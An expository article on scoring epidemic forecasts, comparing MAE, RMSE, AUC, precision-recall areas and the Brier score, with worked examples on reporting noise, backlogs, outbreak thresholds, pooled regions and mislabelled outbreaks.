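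A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median instead of the mean had an absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's. So absolute error can be used to identify skilled forecasters, if they know they should report medians. Held and Meyer describe the experiment for epidemiologists and point out that its results apply equally outside finance.

Gneiting recommends that the organiser of a comparison announce in advance either the score or the quantity that forecasters should report. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) repeats this advice for forecasts of violence. The paper calls it incoherent to score a reported mean by absolute error, because a forecaster who had known about the score would have reported something else. A hub that collects quantiles has in effect already specified the quantity to report. The 23 quantiles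 of the European COVID-19 hub include the median but not the mean, so MAE suits those forecasts and RMSE does not.

### Studies that mix the two

Epidemic studies often calculate both measures from the same set of forecasts. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* reduces each probabilistic forecast to its median and then computes MAE and RMSE from it. In the example of 0 or 50 cases, a team that followed instructions to report the median would have an RMSE of 31.6, which is 29% higher than the 24.5 it could have had by reporting the mean. Using the median for both measures probably did little harm in this study, because the mechanistic model, which simulates how infection spreads through a population, had the lower MAE and the lower RMSE in both simulated outbreaks. The neural network's forecasts came from 1,000 sampled sets of parameters, so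 the researchers could have used the mean of the resulting forecasts for RMSE and the median for MAE with almost no extra work.

Mixing is riskier when the competing methods estimate different quantities. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fitting the same epidemic models to simulated and historical outbreaks, including the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Bombay plague of 1896–97. The Bayesian method combines prior assumptions with the data to produce many plausible curves, which the researchers summarised by their median. The frequentist method picks the single curve with the smallest squared error, which estimates the mean. Scoring both methods by RMSE may therefore favour the least-squares curve, while MAE may favour the Bayesian median. The study assumed symmetric noise in the data, so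 any such advantage should be small once there are enough data to estimate the curve precisely. It could be larger early in an epidemic, when the plausible curves are still spread unevenly.

In *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, Chowell and Luo (2021) have the opposite mismatch. They fitted curves to the mean but scored them by MAE as well as MSE. This makes little difference for a single fitted curve, because they assumed Poisson noise, and the median of a Poisson count is always within one case of its mean.

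The mismatch matters more when the uncertainty is about growth, because growth is multiplicative. If the logarithm of a future count is roughly normal, the mean is 13% higher than the median when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 65% higher when it is 1. Uncertainty about growth accumulates with the horizon, so comparing four-week forecasts requires more care than comparing one-week forecasts.

### The noise floor

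Random noise in the reported counts sets a minimum error for every forecaster, and this minimum is easy to derive for RMSE. Let z be the count the surveillance system would have reported without noise, e the noise, and v the variance of the noise, so that the reported count is y = z + e. Assume that the noise averages zero and is independent of both the forecast f and z.

1. The observed miss is f − y = (f − z) − e.
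2. Its square is (f − z)² − 2(f − z)e + e².
3. On average, the middle term is zero because the noise is unrelated to the forecaster's own error, and the last term is v.

The expected observed MSE is therefore the true MSE plus the noise variance, v. The square root of v is the lowest RMSE that any forecaster can expect.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 30 cases, and two forecasters have true RMSEs of 10 and 20. Their observed RMSEs will be about √(100 + 900) = 31.6 and √(400 + 900) = 36.1. The better forecaster still has the lower expected score, and the difference in MSE is still 300. But the better forecaster's RMSE is now only about 12% lower than the other's, instead of 50% lower.

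Noise also makes the two forecasts much slower to tell apart. If their own errors are normal, independent of each other and unrelated from week to week, the difference between their squared errors has a variance of 340,000 without noise and 2,140,000 with it. An evaluator then needs about 15 weeks of perfect data, or about 95 weeks of noisy data, for the average difference of 300 to reach two standard errors. Few outbreaks last 95 weeks, so evaluators usually have to pool many regions or seasons.

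Noise in a single week's count can easily reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose the noise-free count is 100 and the forecasts are 110 and 130. The worse forecast, 130, has the smaller error whenever the reported count is above 120, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 30, this happens about one week in four. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) derives the same kind of reversal for financial forecasts, where a large enough error in the measured outcome flips the ranking even under squared error.

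Economists face a similar problem with national output, which statistical offices estimate and then revise for years. In *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) compared forecasts of US growth made one, two and four quarters ahead. Forecasts made closer to the target quarter drew on more information, so they should have been better. Hoga and Dimitriadis tested how clearly each version of the official figures showed this, and the most recent version gave stronger statistical evidence than the first release in all 12 comparisons. The parallel suggests scoring outbreak forecasts against settled counts where possible, although a fair test must still give forecasters only the version of the data they had at the time.

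The RMSE floor differs between regions. The running example has an average variance of 45 with Poisson noise, so its floor is √45, or 6.7 cases. A region ten times as large would have a floor of 21.2 cases. An RMSE of 22 would be almost perfect in the large region and poor in the small one, which is one reason not to compare raw errors between regions.

An evaluator who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the observed MSE. If the observed MSE is 1,000 and the noise variance is 900, the true MSE is 100. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, developed a framework for scoring probability forecasts against noisy observations. Uncorrected scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and they change with the quality of the observations. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction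 models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses scores corrected in this way. It treats each of two slightly different records of past weather in turn as the truth, and the difference between them as noise.

Outbreak data rarely come with a second record of the same quantity, so the noise variance is usually a guess, and a guess that is too high can make the corrected MSE negative. Forecasts of the same counts can be ranked without the correction, because it subtracts the same amount from every MSE. The correction is more useful for judging how good the best forecast is, or for comparing regions with different amounts of noise.

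The derivation assumes that the noise averages zero. The error of a surveillance system that finds only half of the cases is always negative, and squared error does not correct for this bias.

### Skewed noise and absolute error

Absolute error has no equivalent of this formula. The best forecast by MAE is the median of the reported counts, and noise that does not change the mean can still change the median.

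Suppose 100 people fall ill and see a doctor every week. In each of the first four weeks of every five, ten reports miss the deadline, and all 40 late reports arrive in the fifth week. The reported counts are 90, 90, 90, 90 and 140, which average 100, so the noise is unbiased. One forecaster correctly predicts 100 every week and another predicts 90.

| Forecast | True miss per week | Observed MAE | Observed MSE | Observed RMSE |
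|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 16 | 400 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 22.4 |

The forecaster who is wrong every week has a lower MAE than the one who is always right. More data would not change this, since both MAEs would be the same after 500 weeks as after five. The correct forecaster does have the lower MSE, by exactly 100, which is the square of the other forecaster's true miss.

Hoga and Dimitriadis prove a general version of this result. Unbiased noise in the outcome does not change the expected difference between two forecasts' scores under squared error and related scores for which the mean is also the best forecast, but it can under any other score. They therefore advise extreme caution when comparing forecasts of noisy outcomes by absolute error.

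For outbreaks, how serious this is depends on the shape of the noise. In one of their simulations, two forecasts had equal expected absolute errors until the researchers added symmetric noise with half the variance of the outcome. The expected errors then differed by 0.005, while the outcome had a standard deviation of about 1. The researchers used samples of 5,000 to 20,000 observations to make the consequences visible. No outbreak comparison for a single region has that many weeks, so symmetric noise is a small concern. Late reports that arrive in batches are a bigger concern because they make the noise asymmetric.

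### A backlog in week 7

MAE is often considered safer than RMSE when the data contain gross errors. We can test this with the backlog from the correlation example, which raises the week-7 count from 30 to 130. Half, Shifted and Capped keep their original forecasts, but Lag now forecasts 130 for week 8.

| Forecast | MAE before | MAE after | RMSE before | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 22.5 | 35 | 27.0 | 48.5 |
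| Shifted | 15 | 23.75 | 15 | 33.2 |
| Capped | 11.25 | 23.75 | 20.9 | 41.1 |
| Lag | 21.9 | 39.4 | 25.3 | 51.4 |

Week 7 now accounts for 45% of Shifted's absolute error and 82% of its squared error, so its RMSE mostly measures one clerical event. This sensitivity to a single week is the usual argument for MAE, and the MAE does rise by a smaller percentage than the RMSE for Half, Shifted and Lag. But Capped's MAE rises by 111% and its RMSE by 97%, because its RMSE already included one very large miss at the peak and a second one changed it proportionally less.

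MAE is less sensitive to a gross error than RMSE, but it has no upper limit either. With a backlog of 1,000 cases, Capped's MAE would be 136, about twelve times its original value.

The backlog also removes Capped's lead over Shifted on MAE. Both now score 23.75. Capped forecast the true week-7 figure exactly, while Shifted's forecast was 15 cases too high and therefore 15 cases closer to the inflated count. Dropping week 7 would give MAEs of 12.9 for Capped and 15 for Shifted, restoring the original order.

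The backlog raises Lag's error the most because it affects two of its forecasts. Lag misses the jump in week 7 by 70 cases, then uses that week's inflated count as its forecast for week 8 and misses by 110. Lag is also the persistence baseline, so these errors change other models' relative scores. The ratio of Half's MAE to Lag's falls from 1.03 to 0.89, and Half appears to beat the baseline by 11% even though its forecasts are the same. A health department could adopt a useless model because of a ratio like this. Hubs have several ways of handling such weeks, and they need to apply them to the data behind the baseline as well as to the final scores.

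### The dispute over which measure to use

Hodson (2022) writes in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that scientists have argued for about two centuries over whether to use squared or absolute error. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was the best choice for normally distributed errors. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

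The modern dispute began among earth scientists in 2005, when Cort Willmott and Kenji Matsuura argued that RMSE could mislead readers about the average error and that MAE should replace it. They had a point, since two forecasts with the same average miss can have very different RMSEs, as the variance term in the earlier equation shows. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, replied that RMSE has a clear meaning and describes a model better than MAE when the model's errors are likely to be normal. They did not consider RMSE better in general and recommended using several measures together.

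Hodson argues that neither RMSE nor MAE is inherently better, because the right measure depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their log-likelihood falls as the sum of their squares rises, so the model with the lowest RMSE has the highest likelihood. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, the log-likelihood depends on the sum of the absolute errors, so the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson also cautions against reporting both measures and leaving readers to choose, because the second adds confusion when the evidence clearly favours one distribution.

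This argument is sound for choosing the most plausible model, but outbreak forecasts fit it poorly. Errors tend to be larger when counts are larger, so neither distribution describes them with one fixed width. Hodson suggests transforming such data first, for example by taking logarithms. A health agency may also care more about the harm errors cause than about which model is most plausible. A hospital that is ten beds short in each of five weeks has the same total absolute error as one that is fifty beds short in a single week. If each can borrow ten beds from a neighbour but not fifty, the second hospital is in far more trouble, and squared error reflects this better.

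Alahmadi and colleagues give the usual reasons for reporting both measures, namely that MAE resists extreme values and is easy to interpret as a number of cases, while RMSE gives more weight to errors during surges. These reasons conflict because an extreme value in outbreak data may be a clerical backlog, which the evaluator wants to ignore, or the peak of the epidemic, which the evaluator most wants to get right. Both formulas use only the size of the error, so neither can distinguish a backlog from a peak.

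The conflict is clearer with more robust measures. Hodson describes the median absolute deviation, which uses a median instead of a mean, as even more robust than MAE. Taking the median of the misses in the running example gives Capped a perfect score of 0, even though its forecast was 50 cases short at the peak. With the backlog, its median miss rises only to 5, compared with 15 for Shifted. Using the median limits the effect of the backlog but also removes the effect of the missed peak.

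Examining the data before choosing the formula gives better protection. If the evaluator can identify the reporting anomalies and handle them by a rule fixed in advance, the remaining large misses are mostly real, and RMSE is a reasonable measure for forecasts of the mean. If anomalies are common and nobody can tell which weeks they affect, the ranking is less likely to depend on a single anomaly when the evaluator uses MAE on forecasts of the median. A list of the largest misses should accompany the MAE so that readers can see whether a forecast with a low average error missed a peak.

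Neither measure shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecast that is always 15 cases too high and one that is always 15 too low both have an MAE and an RMSE of 15, but a hospital that relies on the first will have empty beds, while relying on the second will leave it short of them. Bias, the mean signed error, distinguishes the two forecasts because it is +15 for the first and −15 for the second.

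## Area under the curve for outbreak warnings

MAE and RMSE show how many cases a forecast was off by, but many decisions depend on whether an outbreak is coming. A district needs to know this before it sprays houses against mosquitoes or orders extra malaria drugs. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a forecast separates outbreak periods from the rest. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The result depends partly on which periods the evaluator counts as outbreaks.

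### From counts to outbreak labels

The evaluator picks an outbreak threshold and labels every period whose reported count reaches it as an outbreak. No standard threshold exists. *Sharing experiences*, a study of dengue surveillance in Latin America and Asia, found that only six of ten countries applied a fairly consistent definition. Colombia's was a count two standard deviations above the mean of the preceding five years. Brazil used more than 300 cases per 100,000 people at the local level, Sri Lanka more than 10 cases a week in a local area, and Mexico two or more connected cases. The Maldives had no definition. *Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable* (Brady, Smith and colleagues, 2015) found that the statistical methods agencies use to trigger a dengue response are inconsistent and can't be compared.

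A model's apparent skill depends on how an outbreak is defined. *Prediction of dengue outbreaks based on disease surveillance, meteorological and socio-economic data* evaluates one model from Thailand against two outbreak thresholds. With a fixed threshold of 790 cases a month, the model correctly identified 87% of outbreak months and 93% of non-outbreak months. With a moving threshold, set two standard deviations above the mean of the preceding five years, it identified every outbreak month but only 57% of non-outbreak months.

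The risk score can be the predicted count itself, as in the running example, or a probabilistic model's estimate of the chance that cases will reach the threshold. *Nonlinear and delayed impacts of climate on dengue risk in Barbados* uses 1,000 simulated values for each month and takes the share above the threshold as the outbreak probability. The threshold is the 75th percentile of monthly cases in all the other years, so it does not depend on the counts being predicted.

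### Tracing the curve

An agency turns a risk score into a warning by choosing an alarm cut-off, the score at which it acts. This cut-off applies to the forecast and is separate from the outbreak threshold, which applies to the later count. Each cut-off gives a sensitivity, the share of outbreak periods with an alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of non-outbreak periods with an alarm. Many papers report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. In a weather example from the Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, forecasters warn of temperatures in the top fifth of the range whenever the forecast probability exceeds 40%. They catch 44% of such events, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. A lower cut-off would catch more events but cause more false alarms.

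The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The table lists both rates at each cut-off for Lag, the persistence baseline in the running example, with an outbreak threshold of 60 cases.

| Alarm if forecast is at least | Outbreak weeks with alarm | Sensitivity | Other weeks with alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
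| 80 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 2/3 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the rest. The area is therefore 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.93.

This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. As the cut-off falls, each of the five non-outbreak weeks moves the curve right by 1/5. The height of the curve at that step is the share of outbreak weeks with a higher forecast than that non-outbreak week. Adding the areas of the five strips under these steps averages the shares, which gives (2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/15 = 14/15, the same as counting the pairs directly. If an outbreak week and a non-outbreak week have the same forecast, the curve rises diagonally, which is why the pair counts as half.

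### What the ranking leaves out

AUC uses only the order of the forecasts, so doubling them all or adding 15 cases to each leaves it unchanged. Half, Shifted and Capped all have an AUC of 1.00, but a health department that acts when the forecast itself reaches 60 cases would get very different warnings from them. Shifted would warn it of all three outbreak weeks with no false alarms. Half and Capped never exceed 50, so they would give no warning. Lag, which has the lowest AUC of the four, would warn it of two outbreak weeks and cause one false alarm.

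The department could get useful warnings from Half by acting when it forecasts 30 cases instead of 60, but it would have to know from earlier outbreaks that Half's forecasts are too low. Using AUC in effect assumes that someone will find a good cut-off. AUC also gives all outbreak weeks equal weight, so failing to rank a week of 600 cases above the quiet weeks lowers AUC no more than failing to do so for a week of 60.

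A high AUC alone does not show forecasting skill, since Lag, the persistence baseline, scored 0.93. The baseline can score well at short horizons, as it can on correlation, so papers should report its AUC beside the model's.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the score

An evaluator can raise a model's AUC by changing the outbreak threshold, without changing any forecasts. Lag's AUC is 0.81 with a threshold of 40 cases, 0.93 with 60 and 0.75 with 80. In *Developing a Time Series Predictive Model for Dengue in Zhongshan, China*, a real model's AUC is 0.938 if an outbreak means at least one case in a week, 0.957 for at least two and 0.969 for at least three.

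In *Malaria predictions based on seasonal climate forecasts in South Africa*, Kim, Ratnam and colleagues (2019) built a model for Vhembe, a district in Limpopo province, from temperature, rainfall and the previous week's cases. They forecast 1 to 16 weeks ahead from 416 successive starting weeks. For the AUC, they set the outbreak threshold at the 40th percentile of cases in the malaria seasons (September to May) of the preceding five years. They chose this threshold after looking at the AUC for thresholds from the 40th to the 80th percentile.

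Choosing the outbreak threshold with the highest AUC raises the reported score in two ways. It tends to select a threshold that makes the question easier, and it tends to select an estimate that is high by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries five thresholds, the model's true AUC is the same at all of them, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.03. The highest of the five estimates will be about 0.035 too high on average. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their labels, so the bias from chance is usually smaller than this, but it is still upward.

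A 40th-percentile threshold is also low for defining an outbreak. By definition, about 60% of the malaria-season weeks in the preceding five years were above it, although fewer later weeks would be if cases kept declining. Malaria in Vhembe is strongly seasonal, with an average of 76 cases a week from September to May and 7 from June to August. A model could separate many of the weeks above the threshold from those below it using the season alone.

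In the outbreak that mattered most, the district recorded 418, 528 and 291 cases in three weeks of early 2015. When Kim and colleagues ran the model on seasonal climate forecasts, it missed this surge even two weeks ahead. Rainfall had been below average, and they suspect that people arriving from areas with more malaria contributed to the surge. In a test of about 400 weeks, three such weeks hardly affect the AUC, because each counts the same as any other week above the threshold.

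Kim and colleagues disclosed how they chose the threshold and acknowledged that their outbreak results varied with the definition of an outbreak. They also reported correlation and RMSE, which do not depend on that definition. But they calculated all their accuracy scores using observed weather instead of weather forecasts, so the scores are probably better than the model would achieve in use.

Setting the threshold in advance avoids the problem. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* does this with outbreak thresholds of 50 and 150 cases per 100,000 people. The modellers tuned the alarm cut-off to maximise AUC, but they updated it each month using only data from past months, as an agency could do in real time.

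### When outbreaks are rare

Suppose a warning system covers 1,000 region-weeks, 20 of which are outbreaks, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It gives 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. If 200 of the region-weeks were outbreaks, the same two rates would give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, and 67% would be right. The curve and the AUC are identical in both cases, because sensitivity is calculated only from region-weeks with outbreaks and the false-alarm rate only from those without.

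Singh, Md. Iderus and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Dengue Surveillance Thresholds in Malaysia*, ran into this problem when they tested rules for raising dengue alerts from current weekly counts. They classed 42 of 260 weeks as outbreak weeks. The rule they chose as best, using the Youden index (sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate), caught 60% of these weeks with a false-alarm rate of 18%. They report that 35% of its alerts were right, although the rounded rates and the number of outbreak weeks imply 39%. Like AUC, the Youden index does not depend on how rare outbreaks are. With a stricter limit, 67% of alerts were right, but the rule caught only 23% of outbreak weeks.

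The share of weeks that a rule classifies correctly is no better a guide. The chosen rule was right in 79% of weeks and the stricter one in 88%, while a health ministry that never issued an alert would have been right in 84%.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve directly shows the effect of outbreaks being rare. It plots precision, the share of alarms that are right, against recall, which is another name for sensitivity. The area under this curve is roughly the average precision across the outbreak periods. For Lag, precision is 1/1 when the cut-off reaches the first outbreak week, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average is 0.92. Random guessing scores about the share of periods that are outbreaks, which is 0.02 in the example of 1,000 region-weeks, compared with 0.5 for the area under the ROC curve.

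Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made a well-known case for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, arguing that readers misinterpret specificity when positive cases are rare and so overestimate how reliable a classifier is. In the system with 1,000 region-weeks, for example, a seemingly good specificity of 90% means 98 false alarms for 16 true ones.

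Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that rarity doesn't inflate AUC. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 items, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. AUC stayed the same, while the precision-recall area changed drastically, and subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it did not remove the effect. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. A precision-recall area from a country with frequent dengue outbreaks therefore can't be compared with one from a country where they are rare.

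McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight ranking mistakes. AUC gives equal weight to every wrongly ordered pair, whereas the precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes among the highest risk scores. Suppose a model ranks four weeks, from highest risk to lowest, as quiet, outbreak, quiet, outbreak. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises the AUC from 0.25 to 0.50. Average precision rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the top two are swapped, but only to 0.58 if the bottom two are.

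Whether that extra weight is desirable depends on how the agency uses the forecast. If it can investigate just five districts each week, only mistakes among the highest-scoring districts waste its staff's time. If missing an outbreak is the greater danger, outbreaks with low risk scores deserve at least as much attention.

Giving more weight to the top of the ranking also favours places with frequent outbreaks, because they supply most of the high risk scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly picked whichever random change to the ranking most improved the chosen measure. Picking by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by precision-recall area improved it in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other. A national agency that selected a model by precision-recall area could therefore get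 poorer warnings for regions where outbreaks are rare.

Estimates of the precision-recall curve are also imprecise when there are few positives, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes, and most outbreak tests contain few outbreaks. The two areas always give the same ranking of two models if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, but they can give different rankings when the curves cross. For that case, Richardson and colleagues suggest calculating AUC only over the part of the curve with low false-alarm rates, such as below 10%. This partial area measures performance at the top of the ranking and still doesn't depend on how rare outbreaks are. The limit has to suit the problem, however, because with 980 quiet region-weeks, a 10% limit still allows 98 false alarms.

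There is therefore little reason to replace AUC with the precision-recall area when comparing models across places or periods. An agency deciding whether to run a particular system needs a different figure, the number of false alarms per true alarm at the cut-off it plans to use.

### The Brier score

The Brier score penalizes outbreak probabilities that are too high or too low. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for an outbreak and 0 otherwise: Σ(p − o)² / n. Lower scores are better. Squared error is lowest on average when the forecast equals the mean outcome, which here is the real chance of an outbreak. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

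In the system with 1,000 region-weeks, an outbreak follows 14% of alarms and occurs in 0.45% of region-weeks without an alarm. The table compares a forecaster who states these probabilities with three other forecasters.

| Forecast probability of an outbreak | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 14% after an alarm, 0.45% otherwise | 0.85 | 0.0177 |
| 80% after an alarm, 0.45% otherwise | 0.85 | 0.0673 |
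| Always 2% | 0.50 | 0.0196 |
| Always 0% | 0.50 | 0.0200 |

The forecaster who says 80% after each alarm has the same AUC as the accurate forecaster, but their Brier scores differ. The 80% forecaster's score is more than three times worse than even that of a forecaster who always says 2%. An agency that took the 80% literally would spend heavily responding to false alarms.

The main argument against relying on the Brier score for rare outbreaks is that the differences between forecasts are small. In the table, the best forecast scores only 0.0023 better than always forecasting zero risk, a difference that is easy to overlook and that a handful of weeks could reverse. Evaluators usually convert the score into a skill score, which for the best forecast is about 10% relative to always forecasting 2%. The Brier score also penalizes a missed outbreak and a false alarm equally if the probability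 error is the same, and it can't be used for a model that gives only counts or unscaled risk scores. It complements AUC, which tests the ranking rather than the probabilities.

### Pooling regions with different risks

Pooling regions can inflate AUC, as it does correlation, because a forecaster gains just by knowing which regions usually have outbreaks. Suppose region A has outbreaks in 30 of 100 weeks and region B in 2 of 100. The forecaster gives a probability of 30% for A and 2% for B every week, which provides no information about when an outbreak will come. Within each region, all weeks have the same forecast, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the regions gives 32 × 168 = 5,376 pairs of an outbreak week and a quiet week. The forecaster correctly orders the 2,940 pairs that have an outbreak in A and a quiet week in B, and ties on the 2,296 pairs within a region. Each tie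 counts as half, so the pooled AUC is (2,940 + 1,148) / 5,376 = 0.76.

Meteorologists know that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can exaggerate skill. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so forecasters can only draw at random from each island's usual temperatures. The event being forecast was a temperature above zero. As Hamill and Juras made one island warmer and the other colder, the skill score for both islands combined rose towards that of a perfect forecast, even though the forecasts were still random draws. The gap in scores between good and mediocre forecasts also shrank, which makes it harder to tell which model is better.

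Their remedy is to calculate the AUC separately for each group of places with similar event frequency, then average the results, weighting each by its number of forecasts. The Brier skill score needs a similar correction. In the example of regions A and B, the forecaster's skill is 15% relative to the overall outbreak rate of 16%, but zero relative to each region's own rate. A separate AUC cannot be calculated for a region that had no outbreak in the test period.

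A ministry dividing a fixed supply of bed nets among regions still benefits from knowing which ones are usually at higher risk. A pooled AUC is reasonable for that decision, but the baseline should be a forecast of each region's usual risk (AUC 0.76) rather than random guessing (AUC 0.5).

### When the labels are wrong

Under-reporting can hide a real outbreak, and a backlog of old cases can create a false one. If these errors are unrelated to the forecasts, a simple formula gives their effect on AUC. Let A be the true AUC, a the share of real outbreaks among periods labelled outbreak, and b the share of real outbreaks among periods labelled non-outbreak. Each period may or may not be a real outbreak, so drawing one from each labelled group gives four possible combinations.

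| Labelled outbreak | Labelled non-outbreak | Probability | Chance that the first has the higher risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outbreak | No outbreak | a(1 − b) | A |
| Real outbreak | Real outbreak | ab | 0.5 |
| No outbreak | No outbreak | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| No outbreak | Real outbreak | (1 − a)b | 1 − A |

1. The observed AUC is the sum of each probability times its chance.
2. Collecting the terms that contain A gives a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b.
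3. If A is 0.5, every chance in the last column is 0.5, so the sum must be 0.5 too.
4. Therefore observed AUC = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5).

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves an equivalent result for machine learning with unreliable labels. With good surveillance, say a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.87. With poor surveillance, say a = 0.60 and b = 0.10, it becomes 0.70, and even a perfect forecast would have an expected AUC of only 0.75.

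*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives how the best achievable AUC falls when someone deliberately replaces some labels with random ones. If the random labels have the same share of positives as the originals, replacing 30% of them reduces the AUC's distance from 0.5 by 30%, so an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.78.

Models scored on the same labels share the same a and b, so their expected order does not change, but the gaps between them shrink. With the poor surveillance above, true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.70 and 0.65. Comparisons between regions are less reliable, because a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.78 in the well-monitored region and appear better than a model with a true AUC of 0.90 that scored 0.70 in the poorly monitored one.

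The formula requires labelling errors to be independent of the risk score, given whether an outbreak really occurred. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) state the same assumption for their version in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. Under this assumption, outbreaks that surveillance missed must have the same distribution of risk scores as those it caught, and quiet periods mislabelled as outbreaks must have the same distribution as those labelled correctly.

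This is often unrealistic, since surveillance is more likely to miss a small outbreak than a large one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that when errors depend on the case, the best possible ranking stays the best if, among other conditions, errors are most common where the true outcome is most uncertain. That is reassuring for training a model on plentiful data, but it doesn't guarantee that two imperfect models will be ranked in the right order.

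Testing effort can violate the assumption badly enough to make a useless forecast look good. Suppose 200 of 1,000 region-weeks are real outbreaks, and testing is heavy in half of the outbreaks and half of the quiet weeks. With heavy testing, the count reaches the outbreak threshold in 90 of 100 real outbreaks and 40 of 400 quiet weeks. With light testing, it does so in 30 of 100 real outbreaks and no quiet weeks. A model that gives a high risk score whenever testing is heavy can't distinguish real outbreaks from quiet weeks, so its true AUC is 0.5. But testing was heavy in 130 of the 160 weeks labelled as outbreaks and in only 370 of the 840 others, so the observed AUC is 0.69.

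The formula would have predicted 0.5. Using it in reverse to correct the 0.69 would increase the error by raising it to 0.78. A model can benefit in this way without using testing data, because recent case counts also rise with testing. Evaluators can check for the problem by deriving the labels from a source that depends less on testing, such as hospital admissions.

An alert rule can also overlap by design with the definition of an outbreak. Singh and colleagues defined an outbreak week by two consecutive rises in cases and an increase of at least 10% over two weeks. Their improved rule raised an alert only if cases had risen since the previous week. Assuming that the second of the two rises ends in the week being labelled, a week without a rise could never be an outbreak week, so the new condition could remove only false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 18%, and at least part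 of that gain comes from the overlap.

### One threshold or the whole distribution

Even with correct labels, a score based on one threshold can favour different models from a score based on the whole forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) found this with 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model forecast future values as five quantiles. The study calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability, measured by an index of benchmark results, and their forecasting accuracy. A positive value means that more capable models forecast better.

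They used the Brier score to measure accuracy at a threshold and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to measure it over the whole distribution. CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold and is closely related to the WIS used by the forecast hubs. It is measured in cases, and lower is better. At long horizons, more capable models had worse CRPS in six domains.

| Domain | Data | Horizon | Correlation of capability with accuracy by CRPS |
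|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | about 330 questions | longest of seven | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 50 series | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

All six involve fast growth that may suddenly end. The reversal did not appear for influenza, where the correlation was +0.14, or for simulated series that grew in a straight line before a sudden drop. For measles, it appeared only at longer horizons, and the correlation two weeks ahead was +0.64.

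The correlation with capability had opposite signs under the Brier score and CRPS. For the four game quantities that can fall, such as a treasury or a population, Merrill and colleagues derived outbreak-style probabilities from the same quantile forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. The correlation was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The Brier correlation was positive at all nine, between +0.28 and +0.55, while the CRPS correlation was −0.40.

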